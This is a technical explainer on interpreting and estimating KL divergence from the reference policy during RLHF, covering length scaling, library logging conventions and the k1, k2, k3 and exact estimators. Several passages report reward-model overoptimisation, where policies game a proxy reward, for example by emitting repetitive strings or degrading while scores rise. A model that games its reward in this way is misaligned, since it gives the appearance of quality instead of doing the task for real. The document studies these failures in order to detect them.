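# KL divergence from the reference policy as a sign that an RLHF run has failed

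## KL divergence in RLHF and the two ways of reading it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards the responses that people prefer. Engineers who run it usually plot the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence beside the reward. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model that training began with. Some practitioners take a large or fast-rising KL as evidence that a run has gone wrong, and some stop the run because of it. Others take it only as a measure of how much the model has changed, which could be for better or worse. Stopping a good run or continuing a bad one can waste a lot of compute. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used about 320 GPU-days to train one 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning.

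### What an RLHF run optimises

For any prompt x, a language model gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x). Researchers call a model seen this way a policy. Training starts from two identical copies, usually of a model already trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). One copy stays frozen as the reference policy, π_ref, and the run updates the other.

A third model supplies the reward. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, paid people to pick the better of two summaries of the same post. They then fitted a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns one number, so that the difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a person will prefer the first summary. In each round of training, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make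 high-scoring summaries more likely. The score is a proxy reward that stands in for human judgement, based on about 65,000 comparisons.

The policy does not simply chase the score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a charge for departing from the reference:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, and the coefficient β sets the size of the charge. Averaging over prompts, and over responses that the policy itself writes, gives the standard RLHF objective:

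maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

### The definition and direction of KL

For a single prompt, the KL in that objective is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of producing a response and the reference's. The average covers every possible response, weighted by its probability under the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

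Suppose a prompt allows only three responses, and training has moved the policy like this:

| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log-ratio | Policy probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.693 | −0.208 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.693 | −0.104 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.705 | 0.938 |

The last column adds up to 0.63 nats. Nearly all the movement comes from C, a response the reference rarely gave and the policy now favours.

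This is the reverse KL, and "KL" alone means the reverse KL from here on. The forward KL swaps the two roles and averages over the reference's responses; in this example it is 0.45 nats. Because the two directions give different values, KL is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, although practitioners often call it one. The reverse KL is very sensitive to responses that are probable under the policy but improbable under the reference. It is also the more convenient one to estimate during training, because the policy is already producing samples.

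The formula has no term for quality. KL is 0.63 whether C is the best answer to the prompt or nonsense that fools the reward model.

### Why the penalty exists

The same example shows the penalty's effect. Suppose the reward model gives C a score of 1.2 and the other two responses zero, and β is 0.5. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.12 and no penalty. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 1.2, but its KL is 2.30 nats, so the penalty is 1.15 and the net reward is 0.05, which is worse than not training. The policy in the table has an average reward of 0.66 and a penalty of 0.31, for a net reward of 0.35. To two decimal places, this is the highest net reward any policy can get. Ziegler and colleagues give the general solution, in which the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

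So even a perfectly executed run ends with a KL above zero if the reward model scores some responses higher than others. The size of the KL depends partly on β. In the example, halving β moves the optimum to a 93 per cent chance of C and triples the KL to 1.90 nats, with the same reward model and three responses.

The main reason to penalize divergence from the reference policy is that reward models are reliable only near the text they were trained on. A policy that moves far enough from the reference will find responses that score well for bad reasons. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a positive-sentiment classifier as the reward, it learned to produce strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They also used the penalty to discourage the policy from concentrating on very few responses and, in their style tasks, to keep the text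 coherent and on topic, which they had not asked the human raters to judge.

The KL penalty is no longer universal. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that developers who keep the penalty now typically use a small fixed β, and that developers of tool-using agents are abandoning it. The GLM-5 team removed it, and Moonshot AI's recent Kimi recipes have no reference policy. Engineers can still log KL with β at zero if they keep a frozen reference model to compare against, but then no explicit term limits the divergence.

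### Three kinds of failed run

"The run failed" can mean that the model learned nothing, that its responses got worse, or that it lost abilities it had before. A measured KL value provides different evidence about each kind of failure.

Learning can stop for mundane reasons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer and no reward model is involved. Verma's practitioner's book on the subject, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes algorithms that compare the scores of several responses to the same prompt. When all the scores are the same, the gradient vanishes because there is no difference to learn from. The starting model matters too. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning left MATH benchmark scores unchanged for a model that already solved about three quarters of its attempts. An earlier checkpoint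 that solved about 30 per cent gained twelve points on GSM8K, another mathematics test.

RLHF researchers have mostly studied the second kind, worse responses. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the reward model predicted improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is usually called overoptimisation, which means that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward, a better measure of quality such as human judgement, falls.

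RLHF can weaken a model's abilities in ways that don't show in the responses raters see. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that RLHF lowered performance on public language-processing datasets. The researchers countered this by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates, which made little difference to labelers' preferences. A team that relied on preference ratings alone could therefore have missed both the decline and the improvement. Large losses are easier to spot. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that benchmarks that post-training normally barely moves can drop by 10 to 20 points when something is very broken. Repeated evaluations of one model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, typically vary by about 0.2 points, so such a drop is far larger than the noise.

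### False alarms and misses

Any rule that treats KL above a threshold as failure will raise a false alarm when a healthy run exceeds the threshold and miss a failed run that stays below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures, and lowering it does the reverse. However, no threshold can detect a run that learned nothing because its policy never moved, since its KL is zero.

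Lambert's lecture shows a possible false alarm in a run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with verifiable rewards and β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while KL rises and then fluctuates, and Lambert labels the curve healthy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) argues that, in principle, some policy changes unrelated to the reward raise KL without improving either the proxy or the gold score. It also argues that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while raising KL only slightly.

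A miss of the second sort nearly happened at OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then pushed the policy toward the lowest-rated text, while the penalty still kept it close to natural language. The policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit continuations of innocent passages, because raters had instructions to mark such text very low. The paper gives no KL figure for the run, so we cannot tell whether it would have triggered an alarm, but a working penalty keeps KL moderate.

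*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained in five successive rounds, in which KL loss rose sharply in only one of two failed rounds. In round four, the average internal reward reached its highest value, 0.66, and the logged KL loss peaked at only 0.082, the lowest peak of the five rounds, but scores on external agent tasks collapsed. In round five, one oversized update moved the policy far from the reference, and KL loss peaked at 0.74, which an alarm would have caught. The penalty then pulled KL back to 0.055 while the model stayed stuck in a degenerate state, so anyone who checked only final values would have ranked round five as the most stable. KL was a weaker signal than usual in this project because each round measured it from the previous round's model, so it didn't capture the drift that accumulated across rounds.

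Finding out how often a KL rule errs requires comparing it with a measure of quality that the run does not optimise. The proxy reward is unsuitable because it is misleading when a run overoptimises. The measure also has to suit the failure. Human ratings can detect worse responses, and benchmarks outside the training task can detect lost abilities. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case that both might miss. A policy can shrink to a narrow set of good-looking responses while reward improves and KL settles, and then only a test of diversity or coverage reveals the loss. A team that stops every run at a fixed KL cannot count its false alarms, because it never sees how the stopped runs would have turned out.

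### KL as a warning

The best-known version of the warning reading is a rule of thumb from an older edition of Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL, a widely used open-source library. The FAQ recommends watching the mean reward and the KL, and ideally keeping the KL between 0 and 10, so that generated text stays close to what the reference model produces. It gives no experimental evidence for this range, and it also advises users to look at the generations themselves, where problems that the metrics hide are often obvious.

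A version of the rule still appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which adds a lower bound by giving 3 to 10 as the healthy range for KL during training. It treats a slow increase as fine and a sudden spike as a problem, so the speed of the rise matters as well as the level. Lambert makes the general point most directly in the lecture, where he says a very large KL "usually means a bug or a broken model". The textbook is more cautious, saying that a very large KL can indicate one.

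There is a reasonable case for this view, because reward and training loss are poor guides to whether a run is going well, and engineers need a measure they can check at every step without paying for human ratings. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared good and bad PPO runs to find better indicators and recommended KL, response length and perplexity (a measure of how predictable the text is). Verma uses KL as one part of a pattern called "reference drift", in which reward and KL both rise while the score on a held-out evaluation falls. KL helps explain how the model got worse, but the evidence that it did is the lower evaluation score.

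### KL as distance travelled

Gao and colleagues instead treat KL as "a resource to be spent". A policy has to move away from the reference to improve, and KL measures how far it has moved. In their runs, which had no KL penalty, KL rose throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a rising curve was normal. They wanted to know how much gold reward increased with each further amount of KL, and at what point it stopped increasing. They also limited the comparison to a single optimisation method, because different methods use up KL at very different rates.

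Ziegler and colleagues had already handled KL in a similar way. Their runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare. The researchers adjusted β automatically during training to bring each run to a chosen KL, 6 nats for one style task and 10 for another. They did not class the high-KL runs as failures.

Lambert reads KL both ways. The lecture that connects a very large KL with bugs also defines KL distance as "the optimization distance spent". The two readings are consistent if ordinary values measure how far the policy has moved from the reference and only extreme values suggest a fault, but that requires a threshold for extreme values. The band of 0 to 10 can't provide one without a response length. Ziegler and colleagues' 10-nat target applied to continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. Over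 a 1,000-token answer, the same total would allow 0.01 nats per token.

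## Totals per response, averages per token and averages over prompts

To interpret a KL value, the reader needs to know whether it is a total for a whole response or an average per token, and which responses were used to calculate it. By the chain rule of probability, the total is a sum of per-token terms.

### The chain rule

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

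π(y|x) = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

KL is the average of this quantity over responses that the policy writes. At each position, we can hold the prefix (the tokens so far) fixed and average over the possible next tokens. The result is the KL between the two models' next-token distributions after that prefix. Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives the KL for the whole response, or sequence KL:

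KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E_{y_<t ~ π} [ KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the same decomposition and treats the end-of-text marker as one more token. Neither model can produce anything after the marker, so later positions add zero. No term in the sum can be negative, so raising the length limit without changing the policy can increase sequence KL but not decrease it.

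Calculating sequence KL from next-token KLs requires prefixes sampled from the policy. Suppose that responses have two tokens, and that the reference policy starts with "Yes" 90 per cent of the time and "No" 10 per cent. Training has reversed these probabilities, which contributes 1.76 nats at the first position. After "Yes" the two models have the same next-token distribution, but after "No" the KL between their distributions is 2 nats. The policy writes "No" 90 per cent of the time, so the second position adds 1.8 nats and sequence KL is 3.56. An engineer who computed the same next-token KLs on text from the reference policy would see "No" only 10 per cent of the time and get a total of 1.96. That total is neither the reverse nor the forward KL, and it gives little weight to the responses that training has made common.

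Swapping the two models both in the sampling and in the per-token KL gives a proper sequence KL, in the forward direction. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that learn several tasks in succession. It computes the KL from the old policy to the new one at each token, on prefixes sampled from the old policy, and uses the average to bound how much the model can forget.

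Prefixes can also be slightly out of date during ordinary training. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* is the TRL code for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The trainer can reuse a stored batch of responses for several updates, and by the later updates the prefixes come from an older version of the policy. An optional correction reweights each token's KL by how much more or less likely the current policy is to choose that token than the older one was, but at the per-token setting it doesn't correct for the out-of-date prefix.

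### How response length changes the reading

Per-token KL is sequence KL divided by the number of tokens. A sequence KL of 10 nats is 0.2 nats per token for a 50-token response and 0.002 nats per token for a 5,000-token response.

The total is 10 nats in both cases, so a response sampled from the policy has a log probability that is on average 10 nats higher under the policy than under the reference. This corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the policy. A 5,000-token response can reach this total through differences too small to notice in any one sentence, but a 50-token response can reach it only if the policy's choice of words has changed a lot.

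Length often changes during a run. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, describe longer outputs as a known problem with RLHF models, and they found that one common way of rescaling rewards made their own models' summaries shorter. Suppose a team has chosen a limit of 10 nats per response while its responses average 200 tokens. At that length, 0.05 nats per token is the same limit. Two hypothetical runs show what happens when the length moves:

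| | Mean length | Per-token KL | Sequence KL | Limit of 10 nats per response | Limit of 0.05 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, early | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | Continue | Continue |
| Run A, late | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | Stop | Continue |
| Run B, early | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | Continue | Continue |
| Run B, late | 100 | 0.08 | 8 | Continue | Stop |

In Run A, per-token KL stays flat, but responses grow to five times their original length. A team that watched only sequence KL would therefore stop the run, even though per-token KL had not changed. In Run B, responses get shorter, and per-token KL exceeds its limit while sequence KL stays within its own.

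Per-token KL can still depend on length, because later tokens may diverge from the reference policy more or less than earlier ones. If a policy has moved 8 nats over the first 100 tokens and then adds 900 tokens exactly as the reference policy would have written them, per-token KL falls from 0.08 to 0.008, even though the first 100 tokens have diverged as much as before. Sequence KL better measures how far the distribution over whole responses has moved, and it is the quantity in the RLHF objective. Per-token KL is better for checking whether the policy's wording has become unusual. Logging both alongside mean length adds almost no overhead.

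### Changes that an average hides

The total and the per-token average both combine positions that may have changed by very different amounts. A 500-token response with 0.02 nats at every position totals 10 nats, as does one with 2 nats at five positions and zero at the other 495. The even spread could be a slight shift in style throughout, while the five positions might determine whether the response is a refusal or which answer it gives.

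The point where a response could end is one such position. Suppose the reference policy would end a response there with probability 0.9, and the trained policy does so with probability 0.01. If the two policies agree on what to write when they continue, this position contributes 2.2 nats. In a 500-token response with no other change, that averages to about 0.004 nats per token, although the trained policy almost always continues where the reference would usually stop.

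Some tools therefore look at individual tokens. twinkle-kit, a training library, logs the largest token-level KL and an overall estimate, which are 0.15 and 0.003 respectively in its documentation's sample output. Both compare successive versions of the policy, so they do not measure drift from a fixed reference. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library can exclude tokens from the loss when they have drifted too far from the reference. Huang and colleagues instead marked each token in sample summaries by whether the pretrained model ranked it first, in the top three or lower. This can show where a change occurs, but a rank is not a KL value, and the pretrained model was not their reference policy.

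Averaging over prompts hides changes in a similar way. According to Amini and colleagues, the usual practice is to report the average KL over a collection of prompts. If the policy moves by 20 nats on 1 per cent of prompts and does not change on the rest, the average rises by only 0.2, which an engineer would easily mistake for noise. Yet at 20 nats, the policy's typical responses to those prompts are hundreds of millions of times more likely than they were under the reference, so its behaviour there may have changed completely.

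Training batches make the change even harder to see. A batch of 64 randomly chosen prompts has a 53 per cent chance of containing none from the affected 1 per cent. Each affected prompt in a batch adds about 0.3 nats to the batch average, so the curve shows small, irregular bumps. Separate averages for different kinds of prompt can reveal the problem if the affected prompts are mostly of one kind. Otherwise, a list of the prompts with the highest KL is more useful.

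The average does not include prompts outside the training set. Luo and colleagues therefore object to using KL on the current task as a guard against forgetting, since the policy's behaviour on earlier tasks can change without being measured.

### What training logs call "KL"

Engineers rarely see the full formula beside the curve, and the same short name can refer to different quantities. Even within TRL, the PPO and GRPO trainers use different scales. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation defines `objective/kl` as the mean KL between the current and reference policies but does not specify whether this is per response or per token. However, the penalty it describes is β times the sum over a response, and the implementation follows Huang and colleagues, who plot the average of per-response sums. A user can check the scale by dividing the size of the logged penalty, `objective/non_score_reward`,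 by β, which gives the average total per response.

Hugging Face's GRPO trainer logs `kl` as an average over tokens. As of April 2026, its code adds up the token values on each device, divides by the number of tokens there, and averages the results across devices. It leaves out text returned by tools, which is sensible because the policy did not write that text and a tool responds to the same input in the same way whichever model called it.

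The 0-to-10 rule in Hugging Face's FAQ was meant for the PPO trainer's "objective KL". In a GRPO log, a per-token value of 0.05 amounts to 50 nats per response when responses are 1,000 tokens long, even though it looks low by that rule. A value of 10 would mean 10 nats per token, so an alarm set at that level would hardly ever go off.

A GRPO log may also contain no KL. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation gives a default β of zero, and the trainer records KL only when β is nonzero. Swift, another training library, also records KL only when β is nonzero. A missing KL curve therefore doesn't show how far the policy has moved.

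Some logged KL metrics compare the current policy with a model other than the reference. In verl, a widely used open-source training library, `actor/ppo_kl` is a token average that compares the current policy with the one from before the latest updates. It can stay near zero at every step while the policy moves a long way from the reference. For one alternative training loss, verl uses the same name for the average absolute log-ratio, which is not a KL estimate. TRL's PPO trainer has a similar measure of recent change, `policy/approxkl_avg`, and Hugging Face warns users not to confuse it with `objective/kl`.

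| Source | Quantity | Compared with | How it combines token values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, PPO | `objective/kl` | Reference policy | Sum per response, then average over responses |
| Hugging Face, GRPO | `kl` | Reference policy | Average over tokens on each device, then over devices |
| verl | `actor/ppo_kl` | Policy before the latest updates | Average over tokens |
| Huang and colleagues | KL curve | Supervised fine-tuned model | Sum per response, then average over responses |

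"Per-token KL" is ambiguous when responses differ in length. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens with a total KL of 10 nats and another of 900 tokens with 9 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 19 nats over 1,000 tokens, or 0.019 nats per token. Averaging within each response first gives 0.10 and 0.01, whose mean is 0.055. A GRPO trainer quoted in a file on Hugging Face uses the second method. The current TRL code would give 0.019 if both responses were on one device and 0.055 if they were on separate devices, so changing the hardware layout can shift the KL curve even when the policy has not changed.

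The value of a plotted KL loss also depends on how the per-token losses are combined, so two teams can plot different values for identical responses. verl can average a loss over all tokens, or it can sum or average within each response and then average across responses. AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module*, part of another training library, has a similar setting for its KL loss.

A sampling temperature below 1 makes a model favour its most likely tokens more strongly. Hugging Face's GRPO code applies the sampling temperature before it computes log-probabilities, so its KL compares the policy and the reference at that temperature. Huang and colleagues sampled at 0.7, while *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used 1.0 in its on-policy experiments.

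No fixed correction converts a KL measured at one temperature to its value at another. Suppose the policy gives the first of two possible tokens a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.6. Lowering both models' temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the KL from 0.092 to 0.146 nats. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90, the same change lowers the KL from 0.071 to 0.036 nats, because both models become nearly certain of the same token.

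### What to report with a KL value

To compare KL across two runs, a reader needs to know the reference model, the direction of the divergence, and whether the value is a total or an average for each run. The reader also needs the mean response length and the length limit, the prompts, the sampling temperature, any tokens left out, and the formula used to estimate KL from samples. Instead of "KL = 8", a usable report would give, for example, a reverse KL of 8 nats per response from the supervised fine-tuned model, averaged over 1,000 held-out prompts at temperature 1, with a mean length of 400 tokens and a limit of 1,024.

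You can convert an average over pooled tokens exactly to the average total per response by multiplying it by the mean response length in the same batch. In the two-response batch above, 0.019 times 500 is 9.5 nats. Multiplying the average of the per-response averages by 500 gives 27.5 nats, which is nearly three times too high.

If two runs measured KL on different prompts or at different temperatures, KL needs to be measured again before the runs can be compared. If both final policies and their reference models are still available, the team can have each policy answer the same prompts at the same temperature and length limit, and compute KL with the same code. If the runs started from different reference models, this still only compares how far each policy moved from its own starting point.

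## Estimating KL from samples: k1, k2, k3 and the exact per-token sum

A logged sequence KL is always an estimate, because there are too many possible responses to sum over. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) puts the vocabulary of a modern language model at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With 130,000 tokens, there are more than 10^511 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Without a length limit the number is infinite, and Amini and colleagues expect that no efficient algorithm exists for computing the exact KL between neural language models.

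Engineers therefore work from the responses that the policy generates during training, using the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to each token. An estimator is a formula that turns these probabilities into an estimate of KL. It is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true KL. Its standard deviation measures how far a single estimate typically falls from that average. Both properties matter when setting a threshold on logged KL, because bias shifts the whole curve and noise can push it across the threshold by chance.

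### The three formulas

Most RLHF code uses one of three estimators that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out in a short note. All three depend on one ratio,

r = reference probability / policy probability

for whatever the policy has just sampled, which can be a single token after a given prefix or a whole response. The formulas are:

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

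k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. Its average over samples from the policy is KL by definition, so it is unbiased. A single value can still be negative, because r is above 1 whenever the policy samples something that the reference was more likely to write. Schulman notes that this happens for about half of all samples, even though KL itself cannot be negative. The positive and negative values mostly cancel, and the small remainder is the estimate.

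k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This doesn't change the average, because r has a mean of exactly 1:

E[r] = Σ_y π(y) × π_ref(y) / π(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1

The sum covers only what the policy can produce, so the last step holds only if the policy can produce everything the reference can. Then r − 1 has a mean of zero, and k1 + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any number λ. Statisticians call the added term a control variate. It tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the noise.

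The λ that cancels the most noise depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman set it to 1. That choice also prevents negative values. The logarithm is concave and its tangent at 1 is the line r − 1, so log r never exceeds r − 1. k3 is the difference, (r − 1) − log r, which is zero only when r is 1.

k2 cannot be negative either, because it is half a square. But it is biased. The mean of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, so the average of k2 is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half of KL squared. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, give this formula, and in general it does not equal KL. The error is small when the two models nearly agree. If log r is a small number u, then k3 is e^u − 1 − u, which is approximately u²/2, and that is k2.

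According to Yao and colleagues, OpenAI used k1 for InstructGPT, while DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used k3. Shah and colleagues report that practitioners often prefer k3 for its lower variance.

### When k3 is less noisy than k1

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions, where the true KL is known, using ten million samples per pair. The table gives the bias and standard deviation of each estimator as multiples of the true KL.

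| Estimator | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a KL of 0.005, k3 is a better choice than k1. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a KL of 0.5, it takes 400 samples with k1 and 290 with k3, so k3 loses most of its advantage. The bias of k2 grows from 0.2 per cent to 25 per cent over the same range.

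The comparison stops at a KL of 0.5, but exact formulas for these distributions extend it to larger values. The variance of k1 is 2 × KL, and the variance of k3 is exp(2 × KL) − 1 − 2 × KL. The two are equal at a KL of about 0.63, and above that k3 is noisier. The standard deviation is 2 for k1 and 7 for k3 at 2 nats, and 3 for k1 and 90 for k3 at 4.5 nats.

Language models are not normal distributions, but a general rule follows from a result that Amini and colleagues prove about how k1 and r vary together:

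Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2 × (reverse KL + forward KL)

So k3 is less noisy than k1 only while the variance of r is smaller than twice the sum of the two KLs. As the models move apart, the variance of r can grow much faster than either KL, because r is a ratio and KL only involves its logarithm.

A single token with two possible values is enough to reach the crossover. Suppose the reference gives each token a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1:

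| | Policy | Reference | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Token B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Mean under the policy | | | 1 | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation | | | | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The true KL is 0.368. k1 and k3 both have the right mean and almost identical standard deviations, so k3 no longer has an advantage at this distance. k2 has half the spread but underestimates the KL by 23 per cent. In Schulman's second test it overestimated the KL by 25 per cent, so there is no standard correction for its bias.

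The example also shows why k3 stops helping. With λ = 0.494, both tokens would give 0.368 and the estimate would have no noise. k3 uses λ = 1, which overcorrects. Token B has the lower value under k1 but the higher value under k3, so k3 is about as noisy as k1, with the errors in the opposite direction.

### Spikes from a single token

There is no upper limit on r, and k3 contains r itself. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001, the reference gives it 0.5, and the policy happens to sample it. Then r is 5,000, and the three estimates for that token are:

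k1 ≈ −8.5, k2 ≈ 36, k3 ≈ 4,990

In a batch of 64 responses with 500 tokens each, this one token raises the k3 average by 0.156 nats per token, or 78 nats per response. If the k3 curve had been steady at 0.02 nats per token, it would jump to about 0.176 for one step and then drop back. The k1 average over the same batch would fall by less than 0.0003 nats per token.

The jump is a false spike, because the policy may not have changed between the two steps. If only two tokens are possible at that position, the policy gives the other one a probability of 0.9999, and the true KL there is 0.692 nats on every visit. On 9,999 visits out of 10,000, the policy writes the common token, and k3 gives 0.193. On the remaining visit it gives 4,990. k3 is unbiased, so these values average 0.692, but almost all of them are much too low and the occasional one is far too high. k1 gives 0.693 for the common token,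 which is very close to the true KL.

Clipping large k3 values before averaging makes the logged KL less noisy but too low, because it removes the contribution of rare large values. In this example, clipping at 10 nats per token reduces the average to 0.194, which leaves out almost three quarters of the true KL.

The direction of the change also matters. If the probabilities are reversed, with the policy giving a token 0.5 and the reference giving it 0.0001, k1 is 8.5 and k3 is 7.5. Both estimates stay moderate for tokens that training has made much more likely. A k3 value in the thousands can only come from a sampled token that the policy now gives a much lower probability than the reference does. This is nearly the opposite of what most people would guess from a KL spike, that the policy has started to write something strange.

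On GitHub, vwxyzjn (2025) reported that k3 "blows up" when it forms part of the reward, and was unsure what would happen with k3 in the loss. The problem is worse when r covers a whole response, because r is then the product of hundreds of token ratios. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes severe instability with sequence-level k3 and traces it to the exponential needed to compute r. That work concerns diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right, but the arithmetic is the same. In these cases the estimator is also part of what the run optimises, so a false spike can harm training as well as distort the log.

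### Summing over the whole vocabulary

All three formulas use only the probability of the token that the policy happened to pick. But at each position both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the KL between their next-token distributions is available exactly. The exact per-token estimator takes a sampled response, computes this sum at each position and adds up the results:

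estimate = Σ_t Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) log [π(v | x, y_<t) / π_ref(v | x, y_<t)]

Here v runs over the vocabulary, including the end-of-text marker. In the two-token example above, the inner sum is 0.368 whichever token the policy picks. The inner sum is never negative at any position, so the total can't be negative either. By the chain rule, the estimator's expected value over sampled responses is the sequence KL, so it is unbiased.

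The per-token sum is exact only for the next-token step. The prefixes are still sampled, and KL can vary a lot between them. In the earlier example where responses start with "Yes" or "No", the true KL is 3.56 nats, but the estimate would be 3.76 for a response starting with "No" and 1.76 for one starting with "Yes".

Amini and colleagues derive the estimator by Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard statistical method that replaces a random quantity with its average given some of the information, in this case the prefix. This cannot increase the variance at any single position. They also state a theorem that the total for a whole response never has a higher variance than k1.

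The theorem doesn't hold in every case, because k1's errors at different positions can cancel. Suppose the policy starts with A or B, with equal probability, and then always writes C. The reference starts with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. It follows A with C 25% of the time and always follows B with C. The responses AC and BC each have probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference, so k1 is 0.916 nats for both and has no noise. The exact per-token estimator also averages 0.916, but it gives 1.61 for AC and 0.22 for BC. This example is contrived, and the exact estimator should usually vary less than k1, but that is something to check by experiment.

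The main drawback of the exact sum is the memory it needs. Amini and colleagues point out that generating text already requires a calculation over the whole vocabulary at each step, so the extra sum does not change how the running time grows. But a batch of 32,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 150,000 produces 4.8 billion probabilities per model, and storing them for both models at two bytes each takes about 19 gigabytes, while k1 needs only two numbers per token. Schulman gives simpler code as another reason to store only the sampled token's log-probability, and considers this reasonable when KL is just a diagnostic. A team that wants the exact sum for monitoring can compute it on a few responses, or only every hundred steps.

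Some methods sum over the most probable tokens only. How they treat the remaining tokens (the tail) affects the reading:

- One option is to merge the tail into a single artificial token. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the result is never above the true KL. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that the shortfall is exactly the divergence inside the merged tail.
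- Dropping the tail altogether is less safe. If the policy gives the retained tokens a total probability of 0.9 and the reference gives them 0.99 in the same proportions, the truncated sum is −0.086 nats, which is impossible for a KL.
- Zhang and Ba sum over the top tokens and then draw one extra token from the tail to estimate the rest. This is unbiased however many tokens the sum includes, and it is less noisy than an estimate from a single sampled token.

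Even a small shortfall from merging at each position can add up over a response. If the tail has a probability of 1 per cent under both models and the KL within it is 3 nats, the estimate loses 0.03 nats per token, or 15 nats over 500 tokens. A threshold chosen with full sums would then be too high for a log that uses the merged version.

### The experiments by Amini and colleagues

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model. The reference was a version trained on IMDB film reviews. They trained the policy to write positive reviews with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They used 512 prompts, each the first few tokens of a real review, and drew 4,000 responses per prompt from the policy. The table gives the results when each estimate uses one response per prompt.

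| Estimator | Mean KL (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3, on whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| k1 + λ(r − 1), with λ tuned on 1,000 samples | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Exact per-token estimator | 6.76 | 0.11 |

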